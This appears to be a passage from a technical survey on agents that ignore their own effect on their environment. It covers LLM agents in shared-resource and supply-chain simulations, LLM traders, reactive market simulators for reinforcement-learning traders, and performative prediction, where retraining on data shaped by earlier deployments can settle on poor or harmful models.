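When agents share a resource that regrows, what each one takes now affects how much it can take later. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The fish left in the lake each month double by the next, up to a limit of 100 tons, so all five agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested, keeping the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs. Most of the other models never kept it going that long.

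Taking too much can be a mistake or a sensible response, depending on the other agents. Suppose the other four each take 10 tons a month whatever happens. A fifth agent that does the same collects 120 tons over the year. If it takes 20 tons in the first month and asks for 10 a month afterwards, the stock falls to 80, then 60, then 20, then nothing, and the agent ends up with about 44 tons, so even a purely selfish agent should hold back. But if the other four take 20 tons each, the lake will soon be empty anyway, and the fifth should take what it can. All five GovSim agents choose freely, so a large catch could come from ignoring one's own effect or from expecting the others to be greedy.

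Piatti and colleagues also tested the models' skills separately. Without group discussion, models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test, and on working out the sustainable catch from beliefs about the others, kept the resource going for longer. This suggests that models deplete the resource because they plan poorly, although stronger models tend to do better at everything.

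The best-known remedy from GovSim is a prompt based on universalization, the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to calculate, so the prompt may have worked because it spared them that calculation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the same sentence, including the limit. Testing the limit and the question in separate prompts would show which part matters.

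Universalization also differs from a best response. It would lead the nine buyers to buy the cartel quantity of 5.6 units each instead of the equilibrium quantity of 10. Such a prompt can make a group better off without showing that any agent has understood its own effect.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a successor to GovSim, goes further in ruling out selfishness. It gave four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running. The prompt warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but it didn't ask the agents to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest rate at which it could refill. When demand was 20% above that rate,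 the reserve ran nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs at the standard, low reasoning effort.

The researchers compared this with how self-interested agents would behave in a calculated benchmark. Those agents preserved the reserve when they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, but at 90% they drained it, much as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, because a patient selfish agent would hold back if the others did too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve refills and failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall fell from 46% to 10% of the level at which the reserve refills fastest.

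Like the lake example, the benchmark is limited by its assumption that the other agents also hold back. Each real agent shared the reserve with three copies that were draining it, so taking energy early may have been the best response. To find out, an evaluator would have to hold three agents' policies fixed and search for the best policy for the fourth.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied selfishness directly by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either selfish or collective instructions. The models then turned the strategies into programs, which played in groups of 4 to 256. If strategies written for the collective good still exhaust a resource, selfish instructions can't be the reason. Because the programs are fixed, an evaluator can also measure one strategy's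 effect exactly by replacing it and rerunning the game.

An agent's effect on its environment depends heavily on group size. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, one agent that extracts heavily while everyone else holds back lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by 0.2% in a group of 256. If it does so in all 20 rounds, it earns about 15% more than it would through restraint in the small group, and nearly twice as much as it would through restraint in the large one. A selfish agent that understood its effect perfectly would therefore still take too much. When simulated users could copy the more successful strategies, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, and everyone did poorly. Better awareness of one's own effect would not prevent that outcome, nor would it prevent crowding in many experiments where agents choose the same road, bar or server.

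### Forgetting orders already placed

The beer game is a standard exercise in supply-chain management. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next stage up, and deliveries arrive after a delay. Small changes in customer demand tend to turn into large swings in orders further up the chain, called the bullwhip effect.

This happens partly because players discount the effect of their own earlier orders. Suppose a retailer wants 12 cases and has 4 in stock and 8 on the way, so it doesn't need to order any more. If it looks only at its shelves, it orders 8 more, and does the same the next week. Then all the deliveries arrive and it stops ordering. The wholesaler sees demand surge and then vanish, although customers bought the same amount throughout.

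In *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran this game with DeepSeek and ChatGPT models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5. They estimated how strongly each agent's orders responded to stock in hand and to stock on order. A rational player would give the two equal weight. In every condition, the agents gave less weight to stock on order, as people do.

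This is the most direct evidence among these studies that agents neglect the consequences of their own actions. It also helps to rule out selfishness, because an agent that orders too much must itself pay to store the excess. The regression can't show whether the agents lost track of their orders or doubted that the supplier would deliver on time, and it doesn't cover the agent's effect on the other firms.

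Jiang and colleagues argue separately that the agents were self-interested. Giving one upstream stage a stronger model lowered that stage's costs but raised the total for the chain. Sharing information between stages reduced the swings in orders. When all four agents ran on ChatGPT-5, the variance fell from 31 to 14. But shared information helps agents predict each other, so this improvement doesn't show whether they had been ignoring their own effect.

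### Asset markets with language-model traders

Most asset-market experiments test whether the price stays near the asset's fundamental value, meaning the value of the income it will pay. They don't test for price-taking, although they seem well suited to it because orders or forecasts set the price.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put 20 copies of one model in a market for an asset worth 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded close to that value, while GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles. Neither result shows whether a trader accounted for the effect of its own orders on the price. Twenty traders who ignored that effect would also trade near 14 if they agreed that the asset was worth 14. But the agents submitted price forecasts with their orders, so an evaluator could check whether an agent expects a higher price when it places a larger buy order. Ross, So and colleagues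 (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, varied the share of language-model traders in a market where orders move the price, but they studied correlated trading, not each trader's awareness of its own effect.

In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and their average forecast determines the actual price:

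price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. The agents earned more for more accurate forecasts. They were told that higher forecasts raise demand, but not the formula or the number of other agents. Of the fifteen models tested, five produced bubbles, three (including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini) kept the price at or very near 60, and seven did neither.

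A bubble in this market doesn't show that agents ignore their own effect on the price, because following a trend gives accurate forecasts when the other agents follow it too. Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 when it played with copies of itself. When it played with five Qwen3-14B agents, which tend to produce bubbles, it began predicting their forecasts and followed the trend, which made the price swings sharper. It earned 536 of a possible 1,300 points per round, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320 in the same position.

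The same market could test whether an agent accounts for its own effect if the experimenter told the agent the price formula and the number of agents, and fixed the other five forecasts at 600. An agent that leaves out its own forecast would predict (600 + 3)/1.05, or about 574. But its forecast makes up a sixth of the average and pulls the price down, so the forecast that proves correct when repeated each round is about 569. Under the experiment's scoring rule, an agent that kept forecasting 574 would lose about a third of the maximum score each round.

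## Building a training market that reacts to the agent's orders

An agent can learn from experience how its orders move prices only if they move prices in the market it trains in. Recorded prices don't react to orders, which is why the lone buyer in the earlier example learned from them to order without limit. Adding a flat trading fee doesn't fix this. At a price of 100, a fee of 10 basis points only cuts the buyer's margin on each unit from 10 to 9.9, so every extra unit still looks profitable. The training market has to make the cost of each unit rise with the size of the order.

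On most exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price, and the exchange keeps the unfilled offers in a list called the order book. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, distinguish two ways in which an order moves the price. The direct impact is mechanical, since a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and the next unit costs more. The indirect impact comes from other traders, who react by changing their own orders. Recorded data is enough to calculate the direct impact, because it includes the offers that were waiting, but not the indirect impact, because nobody knows how the other traders would have reacted to the agent.

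Designers can choose between five main kinds of training market, listed here from the least realistic to the most:

| Training market | What responds to the agent | What does not | Data and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed prices, flat fee | Nothing | Prices and other traders | Daily prices; very little computation |
| Replayed prices, impact formula | The price the agent pays, and often the price for a while afterwards | Other traders | Daily prices and volumes, plus fitted constants; very little computation |
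| Replayed order book | Which offers remain and whose orders the exchange fills | The orders that recorded traders send next | A record of every order; a program that matches buyers with sellers |
| Statistical order book | The rate and type of new orders | The rules that generate those orders | Often years of order-book data; seconds to minutes per simulated run |
| Adaptive agents | Other traders' decisions | The mix of traders the designer chose | Little data to run, but much more to check for realism; the other agents need training too |

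### A flat fee against an impact formula

Abbade and Costa compared the first two kinds of market. They used daily data on NASDAQ 100 stocks from January 2010 to January 2026 and kept the last tenth for testing. They trained five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3) to trade, once with a flat fee of 10 basis points and once with the Almgren-Chriss cost formulas. The second version also shifted the recorded price after each trade, and the shift then halved every five trading days. In two of their three environments, they ran every combination with both default settings and settings tuned by an automated search.

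In the main environment, agents could buy and sell stocks but not borrow or bet on falling prices. The clearest contrasts were:

| Agent | Return, flat fee | Return, impact | Daily turnover, flat fee | Daily turnover, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PPO | 34% | 25% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Tuned TD3 | 24% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Untuned TD3 | 22% | 18% | 19% | 1% |

Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the agent trades. Untuned TD3's average daily trading cost fell from $200,000 to $8,000. Of the other tuned agents, DDPG did modestly better under impact, while A2C and SAC did slightly worse. An equal-weight fund of the NASDAQ 100 stocks returned 19%.

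The ranking of the algorithms also changed in the other two environments. When agents chose what share of the portfolio to hold in each stock, TD3 went from the worst of the five under the flat fee (26%) to the best under impact (32%). When untuned agents could borrow and bet against stocks, DDPG's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, rose from −2.1 to 0.3, while SAC's fell from −0.5 to −1.2.

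Abbade and Costa changed the cost model in both training and testing, and report no test of an agent trained with flat fees in a market with price impact. Their comparison therefore can't show how much such an agent would lose in a market that reacts to its orders, or how much of that loss training with impact would prevent.

Trading costs don't explain PPO's lower return either. At a turnover of 1.3% a day, a fee of 10 basis points costs about 0.3% of the portfolio a year, far less than the difference in return of nine percentage points. Under the impact model, PPO's costs fell by 55% while its turnover fell by only about 15%, so it paid a lower rate of roughly 5 basis points. Either the different cost signal led PPO to hold a less volatile portfolio, or the two runs differed by chance. The study describes one backtest per combination, and reinforcement-learning results can vary a lot with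 the random seed.

Untuned TD3 is better evidence that a cost that rises with order size reduces trading. Its average order fell from 1% of a stock's daily volume to 0.2%, and most of the saving came from trading less. The explanation is still uncertain, because with the constants from the earlier example, the formulas give a cost of about 8 basis points for an order of 1% of daily volume, which is less than the flat fee. Unless Abbade and Costa used larger constants, either a minority of much bigger orders must have taught the agent to hold back, or the training run happened to produce a policy that trades less.

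In a crossed test, the researcher would freeze both agents after training, run each under both cost models, and repeat this with several random seeds. The difference between the two agents' results in the impact market is the value of training with impact. For the lone buyer, that difference is 250 if the rules cap its order at 100 units.

An impact formula is limited because the agent learns whatever size of effect the designer chose, and the other traders still behave as they did in the recorded data.

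### Recorded traders that never respond

Order-book replay feeds the recorded orders and cancellations through a matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, and inserts the agent's orders among them. The agent then has to wait behind real offers and can buy only what was for sale.

Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, used this method to train market makers, which quote a buying and a selling price and try to earn the difference. The contracts came from Polymarket, an exchange for bets on events, and paid out according to whether Bitcoin rose over five minutes. Lejmi states that the recorded traders never reprice, withdraw or otherwise react to the agents, and that this amounts to assuming the agents' orders have a negligible effect on prices.

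The assumption is strong in markets with as few offers as these. If the agent quotes a slightly better price than everyone else, a real competitor might undercut it a moment later, but in the replay the agent keeps the trade. Replay therefore probably overstates the profits of a market maker that competes on price. Even so, all six designs lost money on average in the regular tests on markets kept out of training. Their average losses were between 4.3 and 72.3 ticks per episode, where a tick is the smallest price step.

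Lejmi partly remedied this by training each market maker alongside a second learning agent that had a large order to carry out in the same order book, so the market had one participant that adapted. Lejmi dropped a planned comparison without this agent, so it isn't known how much the second agent changed what the market makers learned.

The method needs data on individual orders, but Polymarket publishes only the total quantity on offer at each price. Lejmi therefore had to infer the orders and pick at random which one each cancellation removed, which affects how long the agent waits in the queue. The computation was modest. It ran for 3.2 million steps on a single consumer graphics card, with 64 copies of the market running at once.

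### Order books that respond by rule

A statistical order book generates new orders instead of replaying old ones. In a queue-reactive model, the offers at each price form a queue, and how often new offers, cancellations and trades arrive depends on the queue lengths. An agent that shortens a queue therefore changes the rates at which later orders arrive.

Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, worked out what happens when an agent buys everything on offer at the best price. With probability θ, the model's underlying reference price moves up a tick. If it does, then with probability r other traders immediately rebuild the whole book around the new price. The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices rises at once by an average of

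(1 + θr)/2 ticks

and the next event changes it by about

(θ(2 − r) − 1)/2 ticks

An earlier study of France Télécom shares estimated θ = 0.7 and r = 0.85. With these values, the price rises by 0.8 ticks and then falls by 0.1. If the agent buys only half of what is on offer, the price doesn't move at first but then drifts upwards. Formulas in which impact depends only on order size don't reproduce this pattern.

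Espana and colleagues trained an agent to buy 25 units within ten minutes. About every 25 seconds, it could buy none, half or all of the units offered at the best price. After 500,000 simulated episodes, it paid an average of 1.0 ticks per unit above the starting price, compared with 1.5 for a strategy that bought at an even pace. It finished early when many units were on offer and otherwise waited for better opportunities.

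A reactive market was not enough by itself. A simpler agent, which saw only the time, its remaining quantity and the price, had to buy either everything at the best price or nothing. It did slightly worse than even-paced buying, but clearly better once it could also see how much was on offer to buy and to sell.

The trained agent kept its lead when the researchers varied both probabilities between 0.5 and 1, but all of those tests used the same type of model. The researchers also didn't compare it with an agent trained on replayed data. Some of its advantage came from good timing, which would help even a trader too small to move the price, so the result doesn't show how much the agent gained from learning its own effect on the price.

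Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, found that a queue-reactive model can respond incorrectly to a large order. In their simplified version, the order's impact grew linearly with the quantity traded, and the price stayed at its peak afterwards because the model had no memory of past trades.

They added a running total of recent trades:

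φ = sum over past trades of ± √size × (1 + age/50)<sup>−3/2</sup>

Purchases count as positive and sales as negative, and age is in seconds. When φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the weight it gives to new sales by e<sup>0.036φ</sup>. A purchase of 4 units raises that weight by about 7% at first and by less than 3% after 50 seconds. When φ is negative, the simulator boosts the weight on new purchases in the same way. With this change, the impact curve flattened as the order went on, and the price partly fell back afterwards. The researchers chose 0.036 to match a theoretical impact curve, so the realistic shape is not independent evidence that the simulator is right.

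Noble and colleagues then ran a strategy that traded on a forecast. As they raised its position limit, its profit kept rising without the feedback, but levelled off or fell beyond a certain size when the feedback was included. For a second strategy, they could also leave its own trades out of φ while still counting everyone else's. Running that strategy both ways gives a direct estimate of how much its own effect on the market costs it.

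Another family of simulators uses Hawkes processes, in which each order temporarily makes further orders more likely. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) uses one to show that a reactive market can still leave out something the agent needs to learn. Their market maker had an extremely high annual Sharpe ratio of 129 with no large trader present, but the ratio fell below −90 when they added a trader whose orders came to about 1.8 times the market's normal volume. A version trained alongside a large trader learned to profit from the price drift that trader caused.

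### Markets populated by other agents

Designers can also give the other traders their own rules or goals. Cheridito and Weiss used traders with fixed rules. Some acted at random, some reacted when the order book held more offers on one side than the other, and one steadily bought or sold a large position. About 100 lots (units of the asset) changed hands in each 150-second run. When the researchers posted an offer to sell 60 lots, the price fell much further in the market with traders who reacted to imbalance, because those traders saw the extra supply and began selling too. An agent in this market can learn that merely showing an order moves the price, which it couldn't learn from a formula that charges only for completed trades.

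Rosenzweig (2026), in *Agentic Limit Order Books*, went further and filled the book with reinforcement-learning agents that earn money by posting offers. The only other participant placed random buy and sell orders. Rosenzweig inserted one large purchase and compared the price paths with and without it. When price volatility was below about 4.2 ticks, its effect on the price faded. At about 4.2 ticks the effect was permanent, and above that the purchase set off a self-sustaining cascade.

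The same order can have a passing or a runaway effect depending on the other agents in the market, and the designer chooses those agents. Rosenzweig ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 steps for each setting. With too few agents posting offers, one side of the order book emptied before the end in over 90% of runs. With too many for the range of prices they could see, the price barely moved. Agents of the same type were identical, which Rosenzweig acknowledges is unrealistic. An agent that trains in such a market may learn to handle only that mix of agents.

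### Testing a simulator with an inserted order

For years, researchers judged simulated markets mainly by how closely they resembled real ones, and *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) catalogued statistics for measuring this. But an exact replay of real data resembles the market perfectly and doesn't react to the agent's orders. *LOB-Bench* (2025) points out that a realistic simulation of a trading strategy should depart from the historical data, because the strategy's own orders would have changed what followed.

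The more useful test is to insert an order and watch the price. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) checked its simulator this way, using a large order split into ten pieces, 30 seconds apart. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a much stricter version and applied it to 13 models on five US stocks. Five of the models were neural networks trained to predict the next message in the order stream, much as a language model predicts the next word.

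Their test works as follows:

1. Start the simulator from real data and let it run with no inserted order, to see whether the price drifts anyway.
2. Insert 100 small purchases, spaced so that they make up 10% of market orders. Repeat with sales and take half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels any drift.
3. Repeat the run with the same random seeds, but hide the inserted orders from the model. The exchange still fills them, so any remaining price change is mechanical. The rest of the original response comes from the model's reaction.
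4. Insert a shorter order, stop, and see whether the price falls back.

The plain replay showed no impact, as it should. All five neural networks reacted on all five stocks, and the visible orders moved the price at least three times as far as the hidden ones. The networks had therefore learned to react to large orders just by being trained to continue the order stream.

But the networks' reaction to orders was wrong. The exponent linking price impact to order size ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with 0.5 in the square-root law. The impact was 4 to 17 times too large on AMD shares, and larger still on the one stock missing from the training data. In real markets, the impact of a large order falls back to between half and two-thirds of its peak, but no network showed a convincing fall.

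Suppose a simulator correctly makes price impact grow with the square root of order size, but makes the impact four times too large. For the earlier agent with a 20-basis-point forecast, the most profitable order in the simulator would shrink from 1% of daily volume to about 0.06%. Training in a reactive market can therefore replace an agent that ignores its effect on prices with one that greatly overestimates it.

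Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the networks' memory is too short to retain the price from before the order began. Versions with a longer memory of 4,000 messages also failed, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because an inserted order on AMD lasted about 40,000 messages. However, the models that Naviglio and colleagues fitted to public trades had the same two faults because the fitting wrongly treated one piece of a split order as the cause of the next. If the same error occurs here, a longer memory may not be enough.

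The older statistical models instead produced too little impact. On AMD, a queue-reactive model produced less than a fifth of the real impact, and a Hawkes model produced none that the test could detect. But the Hawkes simulator that Jafree and colleagues used did show a square-root rise in impact and a later fall, so the type of model alone doesn't determine whether a simulator reproduces impact. Each simulator needs its own test, with orders of the size the agent will place.

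Scores for how closely a model resembles the real market can't replace this test. On Microsoft shares, the models that looked most like the real market tended to have exponents further from 0.5, while on Google shares they tended to be closer to it. The test also needs data from many days, because estimates from fewer than five trading days often looked precise but were wrong.

Computing time may determine which simulator a designer can use. Nigmatulin and colleagues needed about 4 seconds on an ordinary processor to generate 40,000 messages with a simple statistical model, 39 to 54 seconds on a high-end graphics processor with a short-memory network, and about 12 minutes with a long-memory one. Espana and colleagues used 500,000 training episodes, which averaged roughly 2,200 events each because many ended early. At these speeds, running those episodes one after another would take a little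 over a day with the simple model, about two weeks with a short-memory network and more than seven months with a long-memory one. Running many copies at once would shorten this.

### Signs that the effect is missing

Several warning signs show up in ordinary training records or take one extra run to check:

- **Profit keeps growing with order size.** The agent's best order is always the largest that the rules allow, or raising its position limit always raises its profit. Noble and colleagues saw this when they left out the feedback from past trades.
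- **Turnover rises throughout training.** The agent may be finding that extra trades cost it too little. This sign is weak by itself, because Abbade and Costa also saw it with impact switched on, where untuned PPO's daily turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9% and tuned PPO's from 0.54% to 1.47%.
- **The price path is the same with and without the agent.** If two runs with the same random seed give identical later prices after a large order, the simulator contains no lasting effect, though it may still charge for impact at the moment of the trade.
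- **Switching off the agent's own impact barely changes its profit.** This is reasonable for an agent that trades a tiny share of daily volume, but not for one that trades several percent.
- **Performance collapses in a different simulator.** A frozen agent that does well in one market and badly in another with similar prices and volumes may have learned a quirk of the first.

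## Retraining on data that earlier deployments have changed

An agent can use a simulator to learn how its actions change its environment before it is deployed. Once the agent is in use, developers often just collect new data and retrain it, but the agent they deployed earlier helped produce that data. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a general framework for this problem, which they called performative prediction.

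In the framework, θ stands for the parameters of a model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that appears once people have reacted to that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

Repeated retraining picks the θ with the lowest loss on the data from the last deployment, D(θ<sub>t</sub>), rather than the θ with the lowest performative risk. It makes the exogeneity assumption, that the data would stay the same whichever θ the developer deployed next. A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back, and optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

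The lone price-taker from the earlier example is stable at 100 units. Buying 50 units is optimal but not stable, because the recorded price would be 105 and a price-taker retrained on that price would order more than 50.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 when nobody forecasts it, and publishing a forecast θ raises the probability to 0.3 + 0.5θ. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast with the lowest loss on past data is the observed frequency of the event, so each retraining sets the forecast to that frequency.

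| Forecast | Resulting probability | Forecast wrong by | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.0375 | 0.2475 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Retraining moves the forecast toward 0.6, where it is exactly right. A forecast of 1 is wrong by 0.2 but has a lower expected error. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. If a forecast of θ results in a probability of p, the expected error is (θ − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term comes from forecasting the wrong probability and the second from the event's unpredictability. Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 to the first term and subtracts 0.08 from the second.

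The best forecast is therefore usually biased. The bias is towards 0 or 1 when outcomes move towards the forecast, as here, and towards one half when they move away from it. Tsoy and colleagues also considered a forecaster that updates so often that each forecast is scored before people react to it. They found that it has an incentive to bias its forecasts only if it is optimised for the next round as well as the current one.

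Neither kind of model is right for every purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the event in the earlier example were a death, the optimal forecast would lower its error by causing more deaths. Retraining would also double the death rate, from 0.3 to 0.6, while the measured error fell in every round.

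Calibration isn't a reliable way to choose a model either. If an event occurred with exactly the probability forecast, every forecast would be calibrated, but a forecast of 0.5 would have an expected squared error of 0.25 and a forecast of 0 or 1 would have none. Perdomo constructed perfectly calibrated but uninformative forecasts that have the highest performative risk of all the available models.

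### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and the three others proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ < 1. The three constants are:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** When the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
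- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** The gradient of the loss changes by at most β when a data point or the parameters change by one unit.
- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss.** The loss curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ, so it has one clear minimum.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the forecast example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to 0.6 halves each time. The stable and optimal models can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the example, L is 1, so the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

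Retraining can fail when people react strongly. In the earlier example where a forecast of P led to a price of 300 − 2P, εβ/γ is 2, so each error is twice the last. If retraining starts from a forecast of 110, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 300 and never reach the correct value of 100. Moving only a quarter of the way towards the observed price each time would fix this case. But if the price rose by 2 for every rise of 1 in the forecast, smaller steps would still lead away from the correct value.

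Retraining can also fail when people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, so their actual chance jumps. With such a jump, no finite ε exists. In the paper's simplest example, an event always happens if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and never happens if it is higher. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no single forecast is stable. Other researchers have proved that even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ exceeds 1.

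Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the developer choose at random among several models. In the threshold example, the developer could forecast 0.5 half the time and a number just above it the other half. The event then happens half the time, and no fixed forecast does noticeably better on the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo proved that any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, produces a stable mixture however people respond. To use the mixture, the developer chooses at random among all the models the algorithm has deployed.

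The number of deployments can be a serious obstacle, because for general convex losses this method needs about a hundred times as many to get ten times closer to stability. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the same two researchers reduced the number to roughly d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the remaining gap from stability. Getting ten times closer then adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. They also proved that if reactions are weak enough for εβ/γ to be at most 1, the average of the models in their mixture is itself stable.

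This could be practical for a model with a handful of parameters, but a platform that can deploy only a few dozen models a year could not use it to adjust thousands of parameters. The guarantee also assumes that people react to the particular model drawn, not to the mixture as a whole. A stable mixture, like a stable model, can also be far from optimal.

### Finding the optimal model

To find the optimal model, a developer has to know something about how deploying a model changes the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort the methods by how much of this knowledge they require.

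The developer can estimate D(θ) by deploying several models, recording which one was in use for each outcome, and fitting a formula for the response. The developer then minimises performative risk under that formula. In the forecast example, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.45 led to frequencies of 0.45 and 0.525. A straight line through those points gives 0.3 + 0.5θ, for which the best forecast is 1. The first two rounds of retraining therefore provide enough data to find the best forecast, as long as the developer keeps the two batches separate and nothing else changed between them. Data from a single model would not be enough, because many lines pass through one point.

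Widely spaced forecasts estimate the slope much more precisely. With 1,000 outcomes for each forecast, the standard error is about 0.15 using forecasts of 0.3 and 0.45, but about 0.035 using 0.2 and 0.8. The developer must also know the general form of the response. If the response is not linear, more data will not remove the error caused by fitting a straight line. Some researchers therefore choose the model with the best worst-case performance across responses close to the fitted one.

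A second method follows the slope of the performative risk, called the performative gradient:

∇PR(θ) = E[∂ℓ/∂θ] + E[ℓ × ∂ log p(z; θ)/∂θ]

Here p(z; θ) is the probability of data point z after deploying θ. Ordinary training uses only E[∂ℓ/∂θ], which treats the data as fixed. The other term accounts for the model's effect on the data. At a forecast of 0.6, the ordinary term is 0, so retraining stops there. The other term is −0.1, so the full gradient is negative and raising the forecast would still lower the risk. This method requires a differentiable formula for p and enough deployments to estimate how the parameters of p change with θ.

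Controlled exploration requires the least knowledge, only an upper limit on how sensitive the data and the loss are. The developer can use the data from one deployment to score every other model. Deploying a different model would have changed the data, but only by a limited amount, so its score gives a lower limit on its true risk. In the example, a developer who deploys 0.6 and knows that ε is at most 0.5 can rule out every forecast below 0.1. The developer then tries models that could still be best, but with many parameters, too many may remain to try.

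There is little evidence of how well these methods work in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset from real deployments that records a distribution map, which describes how the data depend on the deployed model, and most experiments add an invented reaction to a fixed dataset. The time people take to respond to a new model also varies greatly. Traffic may settle within hours of new route recommendations, but loan applicants may take years to adapt to a bank's model. A developer who measures the response before it is complete will underestimate it.

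### When deployment changes the rules of the environment

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when other actors adapt to the deployed policy and so change the transition probabilities. Performative reinforcement learning studies this case and also lets the rewards depend on the policy. Training a new policy on the transition probabilities and rewards that the last one produced repeats the mistake of retraining a forecast on old data.

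A buyer can account for its effect on the price and still miss its effect on how sellers set prices. Suppose the buyer knows that each unit it orders raises the price by 0.1, but its sellers also raise their starting price by 0.1 for each unit it usually orders. The buyer first learns to order 50 units, which is best at a starting price of 100. The sellers then raise the starting price to 105, so the final price becomes 110 and the buyer earns nothing. Repeated retraining changes its order to 25, 37.5, 31.25 and eventually 33.3 units, where it earns 111. If it had allowed for the sellers' reaction, it would have ordered 25 units and earned 125.

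Random mixtures of forecasts remove the need for assumptions about how the environment responds. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that random mixtures of policies do so only for a weaker kind of stability. In Mandal's method, the agent repeatedly deploys a policy, estimates each action's total future reward in each state, and shifts probability towards the better actions, with larger shifts in states it visits often. The mixture of all the deployed policies approaches local stability, where small changes to the policy would bring no gain on the recorded environments.

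Global stability also rules out gains from large changes, and Mandal constructed an environment in which no mixture comes close to it. In a simple version, the agent passes through two stages, where the same action is safe at both and the other ends the run with no reward. The environment reacts to each policy by making safe whichever action gives that policy the lower chance of survival. An agent that chooses at random survives a quarter of the time. If its records contain each version of the environment equally often, changing its choice at only one stage would not have improved its average survival rate, but always choosing the same action at both stages would have raised that rate to half.

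That apparent gain would vanish on deployment, because the environment would make the second action safe and the agent would never survive. Choosing at random is optimal here. Both of Mandal's definitions compare policies on environments that have already responded to a different policy, so even a globally stable agent still ignores its own effect on the environment.

If deployment can change the transition probabilities only slightly, a similar method comes within a fixed distance of global stability. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so total reward is at most 10, and the transition probabilities for any action can differ from a fixed reference by at most 0.01 in total. The guaranteed distance is then 9, which is too close to the maximum reward to be informative. If the probabilities can differ by at most 0.001, the distance is 0.9. Mandal proves that some distance is unavoidable, but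 only for agents with limited data, and the proof gives a far smaller figure, about 0.01 in the first case. The true loss from ignoring small changes in the environment could lie anywhere between these figures.

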